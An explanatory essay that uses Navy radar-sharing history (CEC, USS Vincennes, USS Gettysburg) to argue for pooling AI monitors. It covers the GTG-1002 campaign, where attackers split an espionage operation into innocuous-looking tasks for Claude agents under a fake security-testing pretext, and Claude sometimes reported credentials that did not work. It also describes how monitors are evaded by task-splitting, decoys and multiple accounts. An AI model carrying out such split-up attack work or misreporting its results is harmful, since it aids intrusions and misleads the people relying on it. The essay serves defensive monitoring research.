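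*Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, a review for 2003 by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is less favourable. It confirms the verdict and the approval of full production in April 2002, but lists unresolved faults in how CEC worked with other systems. Some required changes to those systems rather than to CEC, and the review reports no evidence that the Navy would soon demonstrate fixes for most of the faults.

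The Navy fixed the problems well enough to deploy the system, but not completely. In 2008, DOT&E still found faults in tracking and engagement that would persist until the Navy had a better way of matching tracks. In 2013, it judged the version for a new radar aircraft not operationally effective and inferior to the version it replaced. In 2016, it reported that some messages were not reaching every unit, which left ships with inconsistent pictures.

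By 2018, more than 140 ships, aircraft and Marine Corps land units carried CEC, according to a note in a reprint of Bath's article. *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Kunstmann, 2025), an official Navy article, lists five versions, for aircraft carriers, some cruisers and destroyers, other ships, two types of radar aircraft, and the Marines. It credits CEC with "flawless coordination". Five months before the article was published, a tracking exercise with two ships in a CEC network revealed what DOT&E describes as performance issues in both CEC and Aegis, the combat system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers.

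### When one ship's false tracks reach everyone

CEC's designers warned that a rate of false tracks one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network. When rain or a coastline causes a false track on one ship, the track appears on every ship in the network, and may lead others to use radar time looking for something that isn't there. If each of twenty ships generates one false track an hour, each ship has to deal with twenty an hour.

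Reducing radar sensitivity is a poor way to suppress false tracks. Lee and colleagues recall that radar operators often did this before automatic processing, and training exercises showed that real threats then went undetected. CEC's designers instead improved some of the radars and added further filtering in the CEC computer, which removed false tracks while keeping the sensitivity that cueing depends on.

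AI monitors face the same growth in false alarms. Suppose twenty monitors all check one case, such as a software release to which twenty agents have contributed, and each gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent and any single alert sends the case to a reviewer, the share of harmless cases sent for review is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If all the monitors erred on exactly the same cases, the share would stay at 1%. Real monitors probably fall somewhere between.

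To bring the total back to 1% with independent errors, each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one harmless case in 2,000. That makes each monitor less sensitive, like the radars that operators turned down. Monitors could instead combine their evidence before deciding whether to raise an alert, as CEC does. The table compares these rules, assuming that scores on harmless cases follow a bell curve and vary independently. It also assumes that a faint sign of harm raises a monitor's score by half a standard deviation (a measure of spread), and a clear sign by two.

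| Rule for sending a case to review | Harmless cases sent | Harmful cases sent, faint sign seen by all twenty | Harmful cases sent, clear sign seen by only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert, each monitor set to 1% false alarms | 18% | 50% | 48% |
| Any alert, each monitor set to 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Average of all twenty scores | 1% | 46% | 3% |

When every monitor can see a faint sign, averaging the scores catches about nine times as many harmful cases as the strict alert rule, with no more false alarms. But when only one monitor can see the problem, averaging dilutes its score with nineteen ordinary ones. Radars mostly avoid this because a radar whose view is blocked by a mountain sends no measurement, so it doesn't pull the estimate towards "nothing there". An AI monitor would likewise have to abstain when it could not have seen the problem. For example, if a monitor's agent never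 touched the payment code, the monitor should not count as evidence that the code is safe.

### What AI monitors would have to share

A CEC message contains what one radar measured, when, and how accurately. The nearest equivalent for AI monitors would be a record of one action, showing which running copy of which agent took it, when, with what tool, and on which file or account. The record would also need the relevant lines of the transcript, the monitor's score, and a measure of how often the monitor is wrong.

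Sharing only conclusions can lead to double counting here too. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent is stealing data, and one monitor finds evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. It reports a 1% chance to a second monitor, which has independent evidence of the same strength and raises the figure to 9%. If the second monitor reports this back, and the first treats it as new information and multiplies the odds by ten again for its own evidence, the chance rises to 50% even though neither has found anything new. With the underlying records, the first monitor could see that half of the evidence behind the 9% was its own.

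A less demanding safeguard is for each monitor to share only how far its new evidence shifts the odds, and never a total that includes other monitors' evidence. This resembles Bath's compromise of condensing separate runs of measurements. The safeguard fails if two monitors have read the same log entry without realising it, so the entries would still need labels.

Monitors would also need something like gridlock, since they may not score on the same scale. A company could regularly have them score some of the same sessions and work out a conversion, much as ships compare the positions of aircraft they both track. But this would only make the monitors consistent with each other, and two monitors can agree while both are wrong. To decide how much weight to give each monitor, the company needs cases where it knows the right answer, such as transcripts in which it has planted harmful actions.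 Without such tests, a cheap new monitor could be given too much weight, like the 500-metre radar whose error was reported as 50 metres.

Radar geometry suggests combining monitors that have different weaknesses. A monitor that reads commands and one that reads an agent's written reasoning may differ in this way, like two ships looking from different directions. A second copy of the first monitor would probably share its weaknesses, like a second radar on the same mast.

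### A lower threshold after a cue

One monitor could cue others, as one radar cues another. Suppose a monitor finds strong evidence that an agent has misused a password, and 50 of the day's 4,000 actions at the company with twenty coding agents involve that password. The monitors normally flag 2% of harmless actions. If a harmful action raises the score by two standard deviations, as before, they catch about 48% of harmful ones. They could lower the threshold for those 50 actions alone, so that they flag 10% of harmless actions and catch 76% of harmful ones. This would add about four false alarms, whereas lowering the threshold for all 4,000 actions would add 320.

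The benefit disappears if cues are too easy to trigger. The company has about 80 false alarms a day. If each one produced a cue covering 50 different actions, the cues would cover all 4,000, and the monitors would apply the lower threshold everywhere. Cued alerts could then trigger further cues. Under CEC, a ship avoids waste by acting only on tracks that meet its own criteria for a threat. A company could similarly require unusually strong evidence before a monitor issues a cue, and prevent cued alerts from triggering new cues.

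A cued alert is also weaker evidence than an ordinary one. At the normal threshold, a harmful action is 24 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger an alert (48% against 2%). At the lower threshold, it is only about eight times as likely. A reviewer who sees two alerts and treats the second as full confirmation of the first will be too confident. Passing on the score with the alert would help, because a high score is equally strong evidence with or without a cue.

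### Privacy, volume and delay

The ships in a CEC network belong to one side and exchange the positions of aircraft, whereas agents' transcripts may contain customer records, passwords or unreleased plans. Anyone who broke into the pool could read them all. Sharing scores exposes less but brings back the problems of double counting and lost detail. One compromise is to leave transcripts where they are, share short records of actions, and let a strong cue trigger a request for the relevant lines. The Navy also debated sharing data selectively, though to save bandwidth. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Systems Fleet Sensor Netting Debate Intensifies* describes a rival to CEC whose backers said it sent users only the data they needed. CEC's manufacturer replied that its own system now did the same.

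The comparison with radar is weakest on data volume. The Navy's engineers knew in advance that they needed position and motion, so they could reduce an echo to six numbers and lose little, but nobody knows in advance which line of a transcript will matter to another monitor. Sharing less processed data shortens the message for radar but makes it much longer for AI agents.

CEC also multiplies the work, because each ship processes the entire group's measurements. If the twenty coding agents together produced 2 million words of records a day and every monitor read all of them, the monitors would read a total of 40 million words a day, compared with 2 million under separate monitoring. A company can avoid most of this extra reading by having one central monitor read the pooled records once, if it accepts the risk of relying entirely on that monitor.

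Delay matters more when the target can change course quickly. In one of Bath's examples, a radar measures every two seconds but the network can pass on an update only every twelve, so a ship may have to extrapolate the target's position for fourteen seconds instead of two. The region where the target might be then becomes three to five times as wide. Losing more than about 1% of messages also sharply reduces accuracy.

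If an AI agent acts every ten seconds and the monitors exchange records every five minutes, a misbehaving agent can take thirty more actions before the other monitors receive a warning. That would be far too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, but a delay of several hours would be acceptable for the three agents that together set up a nightly upload of customer records, provided the monitors exchanged records before the upload began.

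## Two mistaken shoot-downs: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

A shared picture can do harm even when every track in it is real, if the crew misidentifies one. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet. Nobody on the American side was feeding in false reports, and in both cases someone in the group had information suggesting the correct identification before or during the shooting.

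### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, Captain William Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

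According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), the cruiser's data tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting only a civilian code. The crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

That belief began with the ship's identification friend or foe system (IFF), which sends a radio query and displays the code that an aircraft's transponder returns. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but for almost 90 seconds the system kept checking for replies from the area around the airport instead of following the plane. It received a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The operator thought the code was the airliner's and reported the plane as an F-14.

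The airliner's track number then changed. *Vincennes* had first reported the airliner as track 4474 to other ships over Link 11, an older data link. According to the naval historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, the frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and the cruiser's computer matched the two tracks and adopted the frigate's number. (The 1988 investigation records the change but does not trace the new number to *Sides*.) The computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was told it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the jet, but Rogers was asking about the airliner, which was climbing at about 380 knots.

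### The captain who kept quiet

*Sides* was about 18 nautical miles from *Vincennes*, and its captain, David Carlson, had heard that the aircraft was an F-14. He had the frigate's missile radar pointed at it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. It also gave off none of an F-14's radar signals and kept climbing. Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner but did not tell *Vincennes*, because he assumed the cruiser's far more powerful Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture.

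The official account differs slightly on Carlson's reasoning, reporting that he judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because of its course relative to *Sides*, and turned to another contact. It also reports that two of the frigate's crew recognised a regular pilgrim flight and remembered telling a senior officer, who did not remember being told.

The regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, deferred to *Vincennes* as well. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification, but he agreed to the engagement on condition that the crew warned the aircraft first. The investigators list confidence in Rogers and in Aegis among the reasons he agreed. On *Vincennes*, one officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement continued.

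### How much the track numbers mattered

The U.S. Department of Defense investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information available. It recommended no disciplinary action. It attributed the reports of a descent to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect. It also stated that there had been no mix-up of track numbers on Link 11.

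Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, describes the rival explanation of Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain who wrote a thesis on the case with Rogers's cooperation. Dotterway argued that the crew had seen a real descent, but of the Navy jet. Rogers quoted a draft report in which the Navy's medical team considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misread their displays in the same way. That argument is weaker if the crew members influenced one another, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wasn't sure that those who reported a descent had reached that view separately.

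The tapes show that about two minutes before the ship fired, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. By then the number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots that *Vincennes* later reported for its target. Another operator remembered announcing a descent at around the same time. But the computer dropped 4474 forty seconds after the look-up, and Crowe estimated that reports of a descent reached Rogers only in the last half-minute before the decision to fire. The old number might explain how the idea of a descent arose, but it does not explain the final reports well.

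The official finding that no two aircraft held track number 4131 at the same time doesn't settle the matter, because Dotterway's theory depends on which aircraft held 4474. The investigators also couldn't recover what Rogers and the senior officers did at their own consoles, so nobody can check which number the captain looked up.

It is also unclear whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought this one item was unlikely to have decided the issue, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The swapped track number is therefore a plausible contributor to the disaster. The evidence for the misplaced IFF code is firmer, because the data show how the operator had set up the equipment.

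The stress explanation gained authority as people repeated it. According to Roberts, five psychologists told Congress that stress had contributed to the shooting, but they based this on the official report and its endorsements. Their testimony therefore added little independent evidence.

### The jets marked "unknown"

In December 2024, *Gettysburg* ran air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December, the group struck Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired back with drones and anti-ship missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts how two jets were returning to the carrier when the cruiser's crew mistook them for missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind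 the other jet.

IFF and Link 16, the network over which aircraft broadcast their position and identity, should have shown that the jets were friendly. Both systems had been failing for weeks, and Air Force Times reports that Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening. The investigators attributed the mistake partly to "expectation and false belief" that both were working. The ship's information centre had just changed shifts, and according to The Washington Times (2025) the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

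Other sources of information were weak at the same moment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a helicopter landing reduced the cruiser's radar coverage and that the surveillance aircraft overhead had a radar fault. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes.

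The first sign of the mistake came when the group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, as quoted by Air Force Times, the officer overseeing the battle gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. *Gettysburg* had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order would have come too late for the first jet and probably for the second, but the cruiser had also targeted a third jet.

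According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (people not speaking up firmly enough), but does not mention the faulty equipment.

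### What part the radar-sharing network played

*Gettysburg* carried CEC. In the passages of the investigation that TWZ quotes, crew members describe IFF replies that did not match CEC's tracks, and the investigators appear to count CEC, IFF and Link 16 among the ship's deficient systems. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, says that all three had known faults when the ship deployed.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, goes further in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer writes that CEC was down that night, that the crew knew but had not reported it, and that a working CEC would have made the mistake impossible. Eyer wrote this before the Navy released its investigation and does not name the sources.

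On the published evidence, CEC was a safeguard that failed. In none of these accounts did it give *Gettysburg* a false identity for the jets. The Navy redacted much of the report, so it is unclear whether CEC was out completely or only failing to combine its tracks with IFF.

### One agent's record under another's number

One missile often had two track numbers in the Johns Hopkins simulation, whereas on *Vincennes* one number was assigned to two aircraft in turn. The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose the company with twenty coding agents numbers them from 1 to 20 and reuses a number whenever an agent restarts. A monitor flags agent 7 for copying customer records. Agent 7 then restarts as agent 12, and the number 7 goes to a new agent that is correcting spelling. A reviewer asks what agent 7 is doing, learns that it is correcting spelling, and closes the alert. The company could also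 make the opposite mistake and shut down the spelling agent for what the earlier agent 7 did.

The lasting identifiers that Reid and colleagues call for would prevent this, provided the company never reuses one. When the company finds that two records describe the same agent, the retired number should lead to the surviving record, as 4474 should have led to 4131. Answers that include details the person asking can check also help. If the answer about 4474 had included the distance, 110 nautical miles, a crew watching an aircraft about 20 miles away would have seen that it didn't match. For an agent, the equivalent details would be its task, start time and the last file it changed.

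The IFF mistake needs a different remedy, because the operator matched the wrong reply to the right track. A monitor could make a similar mistake if it collected evidence by location, such as by reading everything from one server. If an agent moves to another server and a second agent takes its place, the monitor will add the second agent's actions to the first one's record. The software that writes each log entry therefore needs to record the agent's identity in it when the action happens, so that nobody has to work it out later.

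### Deferring to the better monitor

Carlson's assumption about Aegis was reasonable, and a monitor that deferred in the same way would usually be right. Suppose a company's main monitor reads an agent's full transcript and misclassifies 10% of cases, while a simpler one reads only network traffic and misclassifies 20%. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 26% of cases, and the main monitor is right in about 69% of those.

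But if the simpler monitor adopts the main one's verdict whenever they differ, nobody finds out that they differed, and all of the main monitor's errors stand. If it reports its own verdict and a person correctly resolves every disagreement, the only errors left are the 2% of cases that both monitors misjudge. Reviewing a quarter of all cases takes a lot of work, so a company might do this only before drastic steps, such as deleting an agent's work or cutting off a service. Each monitor should also record its verdict before it receives the others', because a company shouldn't count on a monitor to disagree after receiving another's verdict, as Carlson did after hearing "F-14".

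Reporting a disagreement achieves little unless it changes what happens next. In 1988, the officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial got a raised hand in reply. In 2024, according to Station HYPO, someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough to get the message through. A fixed rule would make the outcome depend less on how forcefully someone objects. For example, any monitor's dissent could delay an irreversible action until a person has looked at the evidence.

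### When a feed goes quiet

The *Gettysburg* crew drew a conclusion from missing information. How much an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query means depends on whether the equipment works. Suppose 80% of the aircraft and missiles approaching a ship are friendly, friendly aircraft answer 99% of the time when the system works, and hostile aircraft and missiles never answer. The table shows the chance that a contact that does not answer is hostile.

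| What the crew knows about IFF | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
|---|---|
| It is working | 96% |
| There is a 10% chance that it has failed | 70% |
| It has failed | 20% |

The standing rule can make this worse. Station HYPO says that in such an attack, the defending ships were to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, friendly aircraft become targets when the identification system is broken.

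A company would face the same problem if it kept a shared list of approved agents and blocked all others from its payment system. If the list stopped updating, the monitors would block every new agent, including legitimate ones. If the company instead let agents act unless the pool had issued a warning, a broken feed would look the same as a working feed with no warnings, and harmful actions would go ahead. In either case, the monitors should distinguish "no warning" from "no contact with the pool since 14:05".

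A gap in regular traffic can reveal a failed link. The company's 80 or so false alarms a day come to ten an hour over an eight-hour day. If these arrive at random, the chance of a given half-hour passing without one while the link is working is less than 1%. A test message every minute would reveal a failure sooner, but it has to travel the whole route. Eyer blames *Gettysburg*'s combat software for holding up identity messages inside the ship's own computer, which a test of the radio link alone would have missed. A planted alert at one monitor would test the whole route if someone checked that it appeared on a reviewer's screen at the other end. The warning about a failed feed should appear on that screen too, so that the next shift also sees it.

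### Taking back a shared mistake

The mistake over Flight 655 lasted for hours. At 07:19 universal time, 25 minutes after the missiles hit, *Vincennes* reported shooting down an F-14. By 14:45, the regional commander had reported the target as a "probable" F-14 and noted that Flight 655 was overdue. The cruiser's detailed report, timed at 16:30, still described a descending F-14.

An AI monitor's verdict may be slow to withdraw because other systems have already acted on it. Suppose the pool wrongly marks a piece of outside software as safe, and all twenty coding agents install it. If each agent acts every ten seconds, they take 600 actions in five minutes, the time that passed on the *Truman* before anyone gave an order. Correcting the entry in the pool does not undo those actions, so the company also needs a record of which agents relied on the verdict and a way to notify or stop them all.

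A company also needs to decide in advance who can stop its agents. Station HYPO points out that the admiral or the battle watch captain could have ordered a halt to the engagement, but neither did. The company could let any reviewer pause the affected agents for ten minutes without permission, and require a senior person to extend the pause. It would lose at most 200 minutes of agents' work to a mistaken pause. This would be a bad rule where interruption is dangerous, such as for agents that run a hospital's systems or for a ship that really is under missile attack.

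### Would separate ships have done better?

Individual ships misidentify aircraft too. The IFF mistake on *Vincennes* happened inside one ship and did not depend on a data link. In June 1988, the crew of another US warship, *Halyburton*, challenged a British Airways flight near Dubai and ordered it to turn, which led to a near miss with another airliner. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that a US pilot ejected on 4 December 2026 because of what the military called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". We can't tell from a few famous accidents whether sharing makes such mistakes more or less common. That would require comparing how often they happen per engagement with and without a shared picture.

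From the two cases, we can guess what would have changed if the ships had been separate. Without the link, the airliner would have kept its original track number, but the false F-14 report, the gunboats, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time would have remained. *Sides* would have helped no more than it did. The link added one possible source of error, and it did not provide its main benefit because the crew with the right answer did not send it.

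The *Gettysburg* case is better evidence for connecting ships than against it. If IFF and Link 16 had worked, the jets would very probably have shown up as friendly. But the crew also lacked the caution of people who know they are on their own. A crew that knew both systems were unreliable would have had reason to treat "unknown" as truly unknown, and to check by voice with the carrier, where people knew whose jets they were.

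An organisation that pools its monitoring should therefore test how well it copes without the pool. It could disconnect a few monitors from the pool for a day, tell their reviewers, and count how many planted harmful actions the reviewers catch. Repeating the test without telling the reviewers would show how long they take to notice the disconnection.

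## A cyberattack divided among AI agents: the GTG-1002 campaign

An incoming missile is a single object that a ship with a clear view can usually identify. But an attacker can divide a cyberattack among many AI agents so that none of them does anything clearly wrong, and a monitor then won't find the attack by watching its own agent more closely. This is the strongest argument for pooled monitoring, and a campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025 shows that attackers already divide their work this way.

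### Thirty targets and many small tasks

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, tried to break into about thirty organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

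The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. People chose the targets, and the attackers' own software divided each operation into small technical tasks for separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose. The attackers also claimed to work for genuine cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per operation.

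The attackers' software tracked progress and pooled the agents' results across sessions, while anyone reading a single session saw only a fragment of that information. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, so the pooled results contained errors and the attackers had to check them.

Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks, and began developing systems to give earlier warning and new ways to investigate large, distributed operations.

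The case is better evidence that separate checks can fail than that pooled checks work. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic claims less in its own description of the case. The sustained activity might have been noticeable in a single account's traffic, since at its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second. A group that worked more slowly would have been less conspicuous.

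### Harm that exists only in the whole

Suppose a manager can approve invoices of up to $10,000 without a second signature, and a supplier sends three invoices of $9,000 for one job. An auditor who sees only one invoice will find nothing wrong, however carefully they read it, because only the total is over the limit.

Many of the tasks in a cyberattack are also ordinary work for a system administrator. They amount to an attack because one party does them all in someone else's system without permission. The record of a single task may not show any of this. Anderson cites GTG-1002 as a clear example. Reid and colleagues conclude that organisations have to govern the whole system of agents, because governing each agent separately would miss such failures.

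An AI company could instead make each check stricter and refuse every request in a high-risk field. Anderson notes that some newer classifiers try this, but that attackers may still be able to divide up tasks in other fields. Refusing every such request would also turn away the system administrators.

Pooled scores help only if each task is at least slightly more common in attacks than in ordinary work. Otherwise every score is neutral, and adding them up reveals nothing. If $9,000 is a normal amount for that supplier, for example, each invoice gets a neutral score, so someone has to compare the invoices with each other. The permission, the folder and the upload in the shared codebase also have to be examined together.

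### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a suspicion:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is an attack) / (chance of the evidence if there is not)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 users is carrying out an attack, and a monitor notices behaviour shown by 60% of attackers but only 20% of other users. The behaviour is three times as common among attackers, so it raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to 3:999, which is still only a 0.3% chance. A reviewer who opened every such case would find one attack in about 330.

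Now suppose five monitors each notice a different sign of this strength in the same user's sessions. If the signs are independent, their effects multiply:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

The odds of an attack rise to 243 to 999, a probability of about 20%, although no monitor's evidence would justify a review by itself.

For the signs to be independent, attackers who show one sign must be no more likely than other attackers to show the next, and the same must hold among innocent users. The second condition is easy to violate. Suppose 1% of innocent users are professional security testers, who show every sign as often as attackers do. Each sign is still almost three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent user, so a company that checked the signs one by one would notice no problem. But a user who shows all five now has less than a 7% chance of being an attacker, because many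 of the innocent users who show all five are testers.

More signs of the same kind would not help much. There are about ten testers for every attacker, so the chance of an attack, judged from these signs alone, cannot exceed about 9%. To tell testers from attackers, the company needs different evidence, such as written permission from the owner of the system being tested. GTG-1002 claimed to be doing this sort of testing.

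In the extreme case, all five signs reflect one fact about the user, or one quirk of a model that all five monitors share, and the chance stays at 0.3%.

### Five people in one record

The calculation also assumes that all five signs came from one user. Suppose an AI company mistakes five colleagues who share an office internet connection for one person. If each colleague shows one sign, the company would calculate a 20% chance of an attack from the merged record, but only 0.3% from each person's own record.

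Wrongly merging users' records also makes alarming records much more common. If an innocent user shows each of the five signs 20% of the time, independently, only about one in 3,100 shows all five. But a merged record of five innocent users contains all five about 14% of the time. The opposite mistake helps the attacker. If the company takes one person's five accounts for five people, and each account shows one sign, every account stays at 0.3%.

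If the company is unsure whether the five signs belong to one user, it should include that doubt in the calculation. If it is 50% sure, the chance of an attack is about 10%.

### Experiments on divided tasks

Before GTG-1002 came to light, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (June 2025) argued that monitors looking at individual prompts cannot detect such misuse and should track it across separate conversations. Several groups have since built monitors that do this.

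Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, first measured how much dividing a task helps an attacker. They gave nine AI models harmful tasks all at once, step by step in one conversation, or with each step in a new session. The share of attempts that produced at least half of the harmful result rose from 18.7% for undivided tasks to 26% in one conversation and 37.4% across separate sessions. Two of the models were no more vulnerable when the task was divided.

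They then compared ways of detecting the divided tasks in 336 test scenarios. One detector judged each session separately. Their own detector, Magnet, uses an expert-written list of the components that each kind of attack needs. It keeps a permanent record of which components each user has obtained across sessions, and flags a user who has obtained enough of the components for one kind of attack. Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, while the detector that judged sessions separately caught 44.6%.

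Part of that gain may come from Magnet flagging cases more readily. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless cases as the separate detector did. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. If perhaps 1 in 1,000 real users is an attacker, that rate would produce nearly fifty false flags for every correct one. Magnet also can't detect kinds of attack that the experts didn't list, and Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker stayed on one account.

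Brown and colleagues designed a system to detect attackers who use many accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with earlier ones on similar subjects, even if they came from different accounts. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the group has accumulated enough moderate scores, a language model reads the group's most suspicious transcripts together. This happens so rarely that about 99% of requests are handled with almost no extra delay.

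Brown and colleagues hid divided cyberattacks among ordinary conversations and counted an attack as caught if the system blocked any of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the pooled monitor caught 81–87% of attacks, compared with 75% for the separate monitor at a similar false-alarm rate. The separate monitor did fairly well because a long attack gave it many chances to block a harmful request. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, both monitors caught fewer attacks, but they were also compared at a lower false-alarm rate.

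| Experiment | Caught by separate monitoring | Caught by pooled monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman, sessions joined by user | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Brown and colleagues, ten harmless conversations per harmful one | 75.0% (2.7% false alarms) | 81–87% (2.4–3.1% false alarms) |
| Brown and colleagues, a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one | 55% (1.5% false alarms) | 65.8% (1.5% false alarms) |

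Six people then spent two months trying to evade the system. They found that rewording tasks could spread one attack across several groups, so Brown and colleagues changed the system to compare each request with several related groups instead of one. The system also caught ordinary attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts, because people reused variants of the same trick in different sessions.

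Giving a monitor more to read does not always help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested language models on 26 attacks spread over several sessions. A model that judged one session at a time caught 14. A model that read the entire log caught 13, and missed six that the session-by-session model had caught, apparently because it overlooked the important lines among the harmless ones. A model that read a selected part of the log caught 19.

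A detector that keeps only the most suspicious messages can be weakened by decoys, as air defences can. Isak and Dressman also tested a detector that kept only the twenty most suspicious messages from a user's history. It did almost as well as Magnet in the main comparison, but when they filled the history with 25 copies of one session, the share of attacks it caught fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies took up places that other evidence could have filled.

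Monitors also struggle to flag misuse in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied tasks divided within a single conversation, where a monitor can see every part. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, monitors that judged the agent's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But all 17 versions tested did poorly when a flag counted only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and before the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A later flag may still help to identify the attacker, but it can't undo the theft of data.

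### Who can join the pieces

Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers, according to the rules that bind all the interacting agents. The tiers also help show who could pool the evidence.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as the company with twenty coding agents does. It can read all the logs and pause any agent on its own authority, but it still has to assemble the evidence, because the record of a task may be scattered across several agents. A company can also be wrong about which tier it is in. If a customer sends an AI agent to deal with the company's customer-service agent, the system includes an agent the company doesn't control.

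In federated governance, several organisations let their agents interact under agreed rules, for example in an online marketplace. Each organisation can inspect only its own agents unless the rules allow more. The organisation that runs the marketplace may be the natural one to combine the evidence, but the members have to give it that power and decide what it may do with the results.

Open environments have no central authority. Agents meet through public infrastructure, and an organisation may be unable to find out who runs the agent it is dealing with. Nobody has a general right to collect the logs, so pooling them depends on voluntary standards and on who adopts them.

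GTG-1002 has features of more than one tier. Anthropic could examine the Claude sessions and ban the accounts, much as an organisation in charge of all its agents could. But the attackers decided what the agents did, and the targets were separate organisations with their own logs. A target might have noticed strange activity on its network without knowing that others had noticed the same. Anthropic notes that it could observe only the use of Claude.

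Suppose an attacker divides the work between two companies' models, and three of the five signs appear at one company and two at the other. The first company's evidence multiplies the odds by 27, which gives a chance of 2.6%, and the second's multiplies them by nine, which gives 0.9%. Both companies may decide the case isn't worth a review, although their combined evidence gives a chance of 20%.

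### What AI developers share now

The main arrangement between AI developers is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies taking part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

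- weaknesses in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards
- threats to the models, including likely attackers and their methods
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, including improving their monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared security weaknesses, collections of tricks for getting past safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The forum plans to invite other leading developers to take part.

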